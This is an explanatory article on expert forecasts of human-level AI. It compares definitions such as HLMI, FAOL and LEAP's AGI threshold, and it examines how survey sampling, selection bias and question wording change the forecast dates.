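# Expert Forecasts of Human-Level General AI Compared with Narrow AI

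## What is being forecast: one skill, every task or every job

A forecast of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimates when machines will be able to do the work that people do. Experts have been surveyed on this question since at least 2009. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and commentators all make such forecasts, and their answers differ by decades. At the start of 2025, the heads of the leading AI companies were speaking of two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every job by 2116.

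Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology is moving, but a good deal of it arises because forecasters are predicting dates for different events, often under the same name. That name is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use too loosely for anyone to put a date on it without defining it further.

Most of the definitions used here come from two repeated surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and each time invited researchers who had published at top AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

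### Narrow systems and general AI

A narrow AI system is one built for, or judged on, a single task or field. Airline crew scheduling programs are an old example. Such a program starts from the timetable, the legal limits on duty and rest, and the cost of every permissible tour of duty, which is a chain of flights that begins and ends at a crew's home airport. It then searches for the cheapest set of tours that covers each flight exactly once. A large airline has far more permissible tours than a planner could list by hand. By the 1990s these programs were producing better schedules than planners could, but they could not have written an email telling a pilot about a changed shift.

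AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a more famous case. It also shows that "human level" can be ambiguous even for a single skill. Grace and colleagues note that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Their survey therefore includes a harder milestone, beating the best players after training on only as many games as those players have had. This milestone tests how fast a machine learns, so AlphaGo's victory did not settle whether machines could reach it, even though they passed people at Go years ago.

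Translation is a third, less clear-cut case. ESPAI's milestone is to translate most kinds of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a fluent bilingual person with no training as a translator. A specialised translation program could reach that level, and so could a large language model that also writes code and answers medical questions. A forecast about a narrow skill covers only performance on that skill, regardless of what else the machine can do.

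General AI is AI that matches people across nearly all tasks, but each survey defines "matches" and "nearly all" differently.

### The main definitions

ESPAI's first version of the event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." A program that needs a person to check or finish its work therefore does not qualify. "Every task" includes surgery and laundry as well as law and programming. The machines must be both better and cheaper than human workers, but 80,000 Hours paraphrase the condition as "better or more cheaply", which would let a cheap, mediocre machine qualify. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption.

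Surveys define the abbreviation HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a separate survey of machine-learning researchers that also used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", but defined it as machines collectively being able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks. "Almost all" is a weaker requirement than "every", so machines could meet it years sooner.

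ESPAI's second version, full automation of labour (FAOL), is reached when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is very close to that of HLMI. Grace originally meant "task" so broadly that a whole occupation would count as one complicated task, according to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents nevertheless put the two events about seventy years apart, a gap that reflects how people interpret the questions more than what machines can do.

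Both ESPAI definitions refer to machines in the plural, so a collection of narrow systems, one for each occupation and none able to do another's work, would satisfy FAOL. LEAP's threshold requires a single AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) specifies that this system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025. The event counts as having happened when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists, so the forecast is partly about the panel's future judgement. A footnote to the same announcement describes the event as beating *top* human performance on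 the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is a different test.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, usually an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever kind of system causes it. LEAP uses a similar measure, statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Grace and colleagues point out that a narrow AI might transform the economy, for example by designing very cheap energy sources. A general AI would transform very little if nobody were allowed to use it.

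| Event | What machines must do | Physical work | Cost | Feasibility or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers | Included | Below human cost | Feasibility |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better than human workers | Included | Below human cost | Feasibility; it is enough that the machines could be built |
| LEAP's AGI threshold | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | Left out | Up to five times human cost | A product on sale, with no minimum level of use |
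| Transformative AI | Whatever brings about an economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Only so far as the change depends on it | No fixed limit | Adoption, since the effect comes from use |

### Feasibility and adoption

The distinction in the table's last column, between feasibility and adoption, causes the most confusion. Feasibility is whether machines could do the work, while adoption is whether employers hand it over to them, which also depends on law, habit, customers' tastes and the cost of reorganising a firm, among other things. ESPAI's questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." For single tasks, the survey defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to, so a milestone can be feasible while no machine is doing the task.

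The difference between feasibility and adoption matters when people test a forecast such as "AGI by 2030". A bet that office employment will have collapsed by then is a bet on adoption. If the forecast was about feasibility, high office employment in 2031 would be only weak evidence against it, because firms can take years to use what is already possible.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find out whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how that would affect jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests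 that the two groups differ mainly over what AI will be able to do, and less over what would follow for jobs. However, the staff all work for one company and may be unusual in both respects.

### One imagined system

Suppose a company sells a system that does all desk work, such as drafting contracts, auditing accounts, writing software and running research projects, better than the best professionals and at a tenth of their pay. When it controls a robot body, however, it folds shirts slowly, cannot wire a house and would be dangerous in an operating theatre.

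This system meets LEAP's AGI threshold, provided that most of the panel agree. It does not bring about HLMI, because folding laundry and wiring a house are tasks, and both are on ESPAI's list of milestones. Nor does it bring about FAOL, because surgery and truck driving are occupations. Nobody could say on the day of its launch whether it is transformative AI, because that would depend on how many firms bought it, what regulators permitted and how much of the economy was limited by manual work. It might also speed up robotics research, in which case HLMI and FAOL could follow fairly soon, but that is a further forecast and not part of the definitions.

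Small changes to the system would change which definitions it meets. If it cost three times a professional's pay, it would still pass LEAP's cost test, but it would not qualify as HLMI or FAOL even if it could do physical work perfectly. If the company kept it for internal use, it would fail LEAP's threshold because nobody could buy it. If it did a tenth of lawyers' work badly, that would disqualify it under ESPAI's definitions but not under LEAP's threshold.

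Other forecasters' definitions differ in the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes his description of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with all the interfaces available to a person working virtually. The desk-work system would easily meet that description, but it would fail the definition on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, whose question about AGI includes general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours also criticise that question as too lenient, because a model could satisfy its conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which covers only one occupation, so its date is not a date for general AI. It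 places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

### What a median year means

A forecast of a defined event is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then, so the curve can rise or stay level but never fall. About 200 of the respondents in 2023 gave probabilities that fell over time, and Grace and colleagues discarded those answers as logically impossible. The curve need not reach 100%, since a forecaster may think that the event will never happen.

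People usually report a few points on the curve. The 10%, 50% and 90% points are the years by which the forecaster gives the event that chance of having happened, and the 50% point is also called the median year. In the 2023 survey, the 10% point for HLMI was 2027 and the 50% point was 2047. This implies a 40% chance that HLMI arrives between those years and a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an older survey in which the median estimate put the 50% point between 2040 and 2050 and the 90% point at 2075.

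"Researchers expect AGI by 2047" therefore misreports the forecast, which gives a 50% chance that HLMI will arrive by then and a 50% chance that it won't. On the researchers' figures, neither HLMI in 2035 nor its absence in 2048 would be surprising. The most likely single year may also differ from the median. It comes earlier when a curve rises early and then trails off over a century or more, as many of these do. For someone who has to prepare for HLMI, the 10% point may be more useful, just as a builder on a flood plain cares about more than the average river level.

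Journalists can include a forecast's probability even in a headline, as VentureBeat did in *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The headline on the forecast by Lifland and colleagues says that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, looks set to happen in 2027. Their text says more carefully that the Superhuman AI Researcher will "likely" arrive that year, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

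Such conditions can shift a median considerably. The experts' median year in LEAP, 2050, is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100. The median expert gives that only an 80% chance, so the overall probability by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. The survey date also matters, since the 2047 figure is from 2023 and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since presented the 2024 round. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. A fair summary of the 2023 result would be that AI researchers, asked in October that year, collectively gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047 if science continued undisturbed.

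## Choosing whom to ask

The date in a forecast depends partly on who gives it. The earliest well-known predictions of human-level AI came from individual researchers. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped found the field of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether he thought this was nearly certain or only plausible. They also could not tell from one man's forecast what other researchers believed. People tend to remember and repeat the boldest predictions, so the famous ones are a poor sample of opinion at the time.

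### The first surveys

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom, who reprint the results, label the figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, one person answered 10 years, 17 answered 20, 19 answered 50 and 25 answered more than 50, which makes the median 50 years, or 2022. That is 37 years later than Simon's date. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of 20 surveys, Michie's respondents expected human-level AI to take longer than recent respondents do. This counts against the common belief that early AI researchers were all wildly optimistic.

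Two later polls show how much the choice of audience can affect the results. AI@50 was a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. Its organisers asked the audience when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

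Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire to 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers interested in building general AI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in conversation. The equivalent year was 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The two polls used different questions, so they are not strictly comparable. Their respondents also differed, since most people who attend an AGI conference have already decided that general AI is worth pursuing now.

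AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on general AI to predict early dates. People who think general AI is close are more likely to enter the field, and people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these researchers also know the most relevant work best. The same trade-off applies, more weakly, to AI researchers as a whole compared with outsiders.

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question in their 2012–13 survey, which makes it easier to see how the choice of respondents affects the forecasts. They asked respondents to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

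| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
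| All respondents | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The 50% year for all respondents is the same as the AGI group's, although the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies and had the highest response rate. Its members knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised one of the two conferences and hosted the other. If Müller and Bostrom had surveyed only the most-cited authors, the survey's 50% year would have been 2050.

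The groups also disagreed about how machines would reach human-level intelligence. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, 46% of the AGI group included whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer) among their answers, while none of the most-cited authors did.

### Experts and non-experts

The choice between asking experts and lay people matters less if both give similar dates, as Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They analysed a collection of published predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade.

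Armstrong and Sotala's data do not support the comparison between experts and non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert, and they agreed that they had made a mistake. They had used a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one of the categories. That category would have excluded an AI researcher who argued from a model of computing power and could have included a journalist who relied on a professor's opinion. The error does not affect the clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years.

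People still repeat the claim despite the correction, often in a stronger form. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites unnamed research from 2012, almost certainly this paper, as evidence that experts were no more accurate than the public. Even if the paper had soundly shown that the two groups gave similar dates, it would not have shown that they were equally accurate, because most of those dates had not yet arrived.

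Surveys that asked experts and the public the same questions have found differences, though not always in the same direction. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts. According to AI Impacts, their median years for a 50% chance of human-level AI were 2061, 2065 and 2039 respectively, so the non-experts expected it more than twenty years sooner. In LEAP's first three rounds, which began in 2025, the public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts and more on 21%. Those rounds asked about matters such as self-driving taxis and AI-discovered drugs, and eight years of rapid progress separate the two surveys. Even so, adding or subtracting a few years won't reliably turn a public poll into an expert forecast.

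### How ESPAI recruits researchers

For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues recruit from lists of published papers instead of conference audiences. In 2023 they looked for everyone who had published the previous year at any of six venues, and found about 21,800 people. The venues were the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 did not work. They received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses. Because the venues are public, an outsider can check who was eligible, and the organisers cannot favour people whose views they already know.

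Grace and colleagues tested whether to pay respondents before they sent out the main survey, which took about 16 minutes. In a pilot, they offered 5% of the addresses $50, or the same sum for charity, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. Payment matters most for people with little interest in the subject, since those with strong opinions might well have answered without it.

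The invitation described the subject vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views. But it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. The HLMI date is therefore based on 1,714 usable answers, and the FAOL date on 774. Because the selection was random, these smaller groups should still resemble the full set of respondents.

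To check whether the respondents resembled the field, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

Such gaps distort a date only if the under-represented people would have given different answers. Neither citation counts nor time in the field made a significant difference to the HLMI date, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Asian-educated respondents also expected it sooner in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A survey of only researchers educated in North America or Europe would therefore have produced a noticeably later date.

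The lower Asian response rate has a much smaller effect. About 39% of the respondents whose HLMI forecasts can be sorted by region had a first degree from Asia. If people with Asian first degrees had responded at the average rate, that share would have been roughly 46%. Adding seven percentage points of people who forecast HLMI 11 years earlier would bring the combined date forward by about a year at most.

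The choice of venues also made little difference to forecasts of HLMI. In 2022 the team wrote only to a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2023 it added four venues. The year by which people gave HLMI a 50% chance differed by about a quarter of a year between those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had published only at the new venues.

The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts describe it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round was much larger.

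### The charge of selection bias

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 invitation did not reply, and nobody knows what dates they would have given. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Other critics are concerned instead about people who take part because they fear advanced AI.

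In a discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a reader noticed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and asked whether the logo had attracted sympathetic respondents. The answer was that the organisers had no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it.

The 2023 comparison with non-respondents partly addressed this concern, and Grace gave a fuller reply in her FAQ for AI Impacts. She reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations have had similar response rates. The overall response rate is also ordinary for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested that about 10% was normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a rate of 4%.

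Grace also argues that if the survey's content had put off many sceptics, more people should have given up partway through. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% had thought that much about when HLMI would arrive. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to reply, and that some people refuse because they dislike the project. A very small informal poll suggested that such refusals might account for a tenth of non-respondents.

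This is good evidence against the charge that a small group of worried researchers produced the results, but it is less conclusive about the forecast dates. Grace's most direct check was on extinction risk, where the median estimate stayed at 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social impacts of such machines. The HLMI date might be less stable. If believers in rapid progress were slightly more likely to reply across the whole field, that would also be hard to detect by comparing citations, employers and regions.

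A smaller random sample with higher pay might reduce this risk. Adding respondents reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce bias if the same kinds of people keep declining. Grace puts the cost of paying respondents at about $100,000. At $300 each, the same money would pay about 330 researchers, more than the 259 who answered the HLMI question in 2016. If the higher payment persuaded most of the sample to reply, the missing answers could change the date far less.

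### Asking the same people again

When two surveys question different people, a change in the forecast date could mean that researchers have changed their minds or that different researchers replied. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed two groups for *Forecasting AI Progress*, mostly in late 2019. The larger group came from the 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, of whom 524 replied and 296 gave usable forecasts. They gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers by the same method, they got 2058, so opinion seemed to have barely changed.

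The team also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. A member of the team has confirmed, in the discussion of the *2022 AI expert survey results*, that these people received exactly the same question as before. The year by which their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, so in a little over three years the forecast wait grew from 46 years to 57.

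The shift was not statistically significant, and in a group of 49, a few people who revised their answers sharply could have caused much of it. The group was also unrepresentative, since only 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This may help explain why the group's dates were late in both years, but it cannot explain why the same people's dates moved. The result is weak evidence that some researchers had become more cautious, which the comparison between two different samples could not have shown.

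ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had different respondents. The 2023 survey recruited more widely, but Grace and colleagues found that its NeurIPS and ICML authors held very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider recruitment does not explain the change. The surveys cannot show how many individual researchers changed their minds.

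### Fixed panels, open crowds and company leaders

LEAP avoids this problem by keeping the same panel. The Forecasting Research Institute has sent its members new questions roughly every month since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. At its launch, the panel had more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Members also explain their forecasts, writing 1.7 million words in the first three rounds, so researchers can examine why members disagree as well as by how much.

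This design is good for comparing groups because everyone answers the same question at the same time. The Institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in only 32, or about 8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. On those questions, it seems to matter little whether one asks economists or computer scientists. But the groups are fairly small, so these comparisons could miss moderate differences. Only 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), too few to say much about how insiders differ from everyone else.

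LEAP is less suited to describing what a whole profession thinks. The Institute chose its experts for their standing, and people willing to make forecasts every month for three years may be unusual in other ways. The public group consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier studies. The Institute weights their answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age and education, but this cannot remove the effect of an unusual interest in forecasting. The superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that were resolved fairly quickly, so their record is weaker evidence about events decades away.

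Anyone can open an account on Metaculus, choose which questions to answer and revise a forecast at any time. The site's combined forecast can change within days of a new AI model's release, while survey results may take a year or more to appear. Metaculus scores its members once the answers are known, which gives them a reason to take care and lets readers check their records.

However, nobody can calculate a response rate for an open crowd or describe the people who stayed away. Those who expect general AI soon may be more likely to visit a question about it. Members can usually see the crowd's forecast before they enter their own, so their answers are not fully independent. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues note that the median year on Metaculus's question about general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The median alone does not show whether existing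 members changed their minds or newcomers with earlier dates joined.

The leaders of AI companies know things that the other groups don't, such as how unreleased models perform, how much computing power their companies have ordered and which research methods are working. They also have reasons to favour early dates, since they raise money and recruit staff on the promise of what AI will soon do. The selection effect at AGI conferences is probably stronger among these leaders, because someone who thought general AI was a century away would be unlikely to run a company trying to build it.

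Leaders' statements are also hard to score. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That could mean a probability of 10% or 90%. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gave a range of five to ten years for something one could reasonably call AGI, but no probability. Leaders also choose when to speak and which definition to use, and they don't have to announce when they change their minds.

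Such statements are better evidence of what a company is preparing for than of when general AI will arrive. Outsiders learn the most about timing from statements that go against the speaker's interests, as when a chief executive who is raising money says the technology will take longer than expected.

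## Wording the question

A survey team can measure how much wording matters by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. A large difference between the groups' answers must then come from the wording. ESPAI has done this since 2016. In 2023, one change of wording moved the forecast date of human-level AI by 17 years, and another moved it by about 70. By comparison, the forecasts of the four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed differed by at most ten years.

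### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI gives some respondents the HLMI question, about every task, and others the FAOL question, about every occupation. Grace and colleagues list the results of three rounds:

| Survey | HLMI: 10% year | HLMI: 50% year | FAOL: 10% year | FAOL: 50% year | Gap at 50% | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years | 259, 97 |
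| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years | 1,714, 774 |

Some accounts give the 2016 survey's forecast year for full automation of labor (FAOL) as 2136 instead of 2138 because of rounding. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the wait as 122 years in its main text and 120 in its summary.

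The gap looks incoherent because HLMI should imply FAOL. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, since a job such as surgery is either a collection of tasks or one long, complicated task. FAOL should therefore never get a lower probability than HLMI by any given year. A gap in the other direction would make sense, because some tasks belong to no occupation and machines might master them last.

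The two questions went to different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were chosen at random, so one of them would presumably have given very different answers if asked the other's question.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is present in the raw data, so the method of combining the answers did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median respondent in 2023 expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years and of FAOL in 70. Other respondents gave probabilities instead of dates. Their median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years but only a 10% chance of FAOL within 50.

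### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group might therefore have allowed for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research, which would make their dates later.

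The instruction to assume no disruption may account for a few years of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but not for most of it. In Adamczewski's figures, among people who gave probabilities for set years, the average chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3%, and the average chance of FAOL was 6.0%. If both groups held the same view of the technology and differed only in allowing for disruption, the FAOL group would have had to expect roughly a two-in-three chance that a disaster would hold AI back within a decade, which hardly anyone believes.

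The other difference is that the FAOL group first answered questions about individual jobs. They forecast when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and forecast a date for that too. Someone who has just decided that, say, research mathematicians won't be automatable until 2100 can't sensibly give an earlier date for FAOL. The HLMI group wasn't prompted to look for hard cases.

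This probably matters, but respondents give late dates even before they reach the final steps. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, and the median answer for FAOL by the same year was 2%. These two figures are consistent, since machines cannot do every job until they can do an AI researcher's. However, the median answer for HLMI by 2043 was 30%. HLMI includes the ability to do AI research, so respondents were treating HLMI as more likely than one of the abilities it requires.

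Forecasts for narrow milestones show a similar pattern, even though those questions don't mention occupations. In the combined 2023 forecasts, the 50% year for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics came after the 50% year for HLMI, although HLMI covers every task, including that one. This suggests that the inconsistency comes from the HLMI question, where people seem to give an earlier date for "every task" than they would if they considered the difficult tasks one by one. The answers about jobs are more consistent with one another, but they could all be too cautious, so the FAOL date is not necessarily more accurate.

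Respondents may have thought the questions described two different events. Someone who takes "task" to mean something short and separate, such as reading a scan or drafting a clause, could believe that machines will do every task long before they can do a whole job. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, keeping a project going for months and dealing with whatever comes up. The two dates are consistent under this reading of "task", though it is narrower than the one Grace intended.

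Respondents may also have forecast the adoption of AI rather than its feasibility, since the word "occupation" brings employment to mind. 80,000 Hours suggests that they may have imagined a world in which humans still work in a few roles, such as the priesthood. Both definitions exclude such cases, so anyone who reasoned this way answered a different question from the one asked.

Adamczewski found some evidence that respondents interpreted FAOL in different ways. The probabilities they gave for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. Two interpretations of FAOL could produce this pattern, but so could real disagreement about the technology or the mixture of question formats in the data. The belief that FAOL will never happen explains little of the pattern. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million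 years, and the averages imply that only three or four people in the relevant group gave that answer for a 50% chance of FAOL.

The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of the occupational wording and the prompts to think about specific jobs, with the instruction about science adding a little. The survey cannot separate the first two, because everyone who saw the FAOL definition also saw the questions about jobs. Another survey could separate them by giving half of the FAOL group only the definition. It could also show some people both definitions and ask whether they want to change either date, to find out how many think the definitions describe different events.

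Readers rarely learn that the two dates differ. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six of these reported only HLMI, and one reported both. The sample is small, but it suggests that the earlier date is presented as the view of AI researchers largely because writers chose it. Adamczewski prefers to pool the two sets of answers. Together with his other changes to the analysis, this gives a median year of 2073. Pooling makes it harder for writers to report only the date they prefer, but no respondent was asked about the pooled event.

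### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI also asks for forecasts in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents give the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI has arrived. In the fixed-years version, they give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions ask for three points on a curve of probability over time, so a person with a settled forecast would give points on the same curve either way.

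In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned equal numbers of respondents to the two versions, and each person kept the same version throughout the survey. For HLMI, 875 people answered with years and 837 with probabilities. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 among those who named years, and by 2057 among those who gave probabilities.

The same thing happens with narrower questions. Half of those who gave probabilities thought machines had at most a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. About 85% of those who named years thought the chance would reach 50% by then. In the 2016 data, Grace and colleagues found that people who named years gave HLMI dates roughly 30% nearer, after allowing for region, seniority, citations and gender. That result only just reached statistical significance, but they saw the effect in all their forecasting questions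 and in their pilot studies.

One possible cause is that people take hints from the numbers they are shown. People given a list that runs from 10 to 40 years may assume that these are sensible periods to consider, and a cautious person may give a low probability for the first and raise it gradually. The fixed-probabilities version offers no dates but asks for the year by which HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving. A respondent who sees a 20% chance that HLMI will never arrive can only accurately answer "never", but may name a year anyway. The median answer for 90% was 50 years, whereas people asked for probabilities gave HLMI only a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years.

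The longest period ESPAI asks about is 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for FAOL and most other milestones. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable. This difference can't explain why respondents expect FAOL so much later than HLMI, because the gap is just as obvious among those who saw no set periods.

Research on forecasting gives no clear guidance about which version of the question produces more accurate answers, according to Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper, so ESPAI averages the two. The average is a reasonable compromise, but the 2047 figure depends partly on the decision to use equal numbers of each version. The same researchers, with the same opinions, would have produced a headline figure of 2040 if they had all been asked to name years.

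This kind of wording distorts comparisons much less when the surveys use the same questions. In 2022, the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. In 2023, even the version of the question that produced the later forecast put it 34 years away, so researchers had clearly come to expect HLMI sooner. The surveys are better evidence of that shift than of HLMI arriving in any particular year.

Wording can have larger effects when people estimate very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Forecast dates for general AI are less vulnerable to this effect because few people think the chances are that small, but Grace and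 colleagues accept that framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of their own combined forecasts.

### Asking what the panel will say

Some questions are hard to score because no record will settle them. In 2030, for example, people will probably still disagree about whether AI progress since 2025 was fast or slow. To reward accurate forecasts on this subject, LEAP tied the answer to the panel's own opinion.

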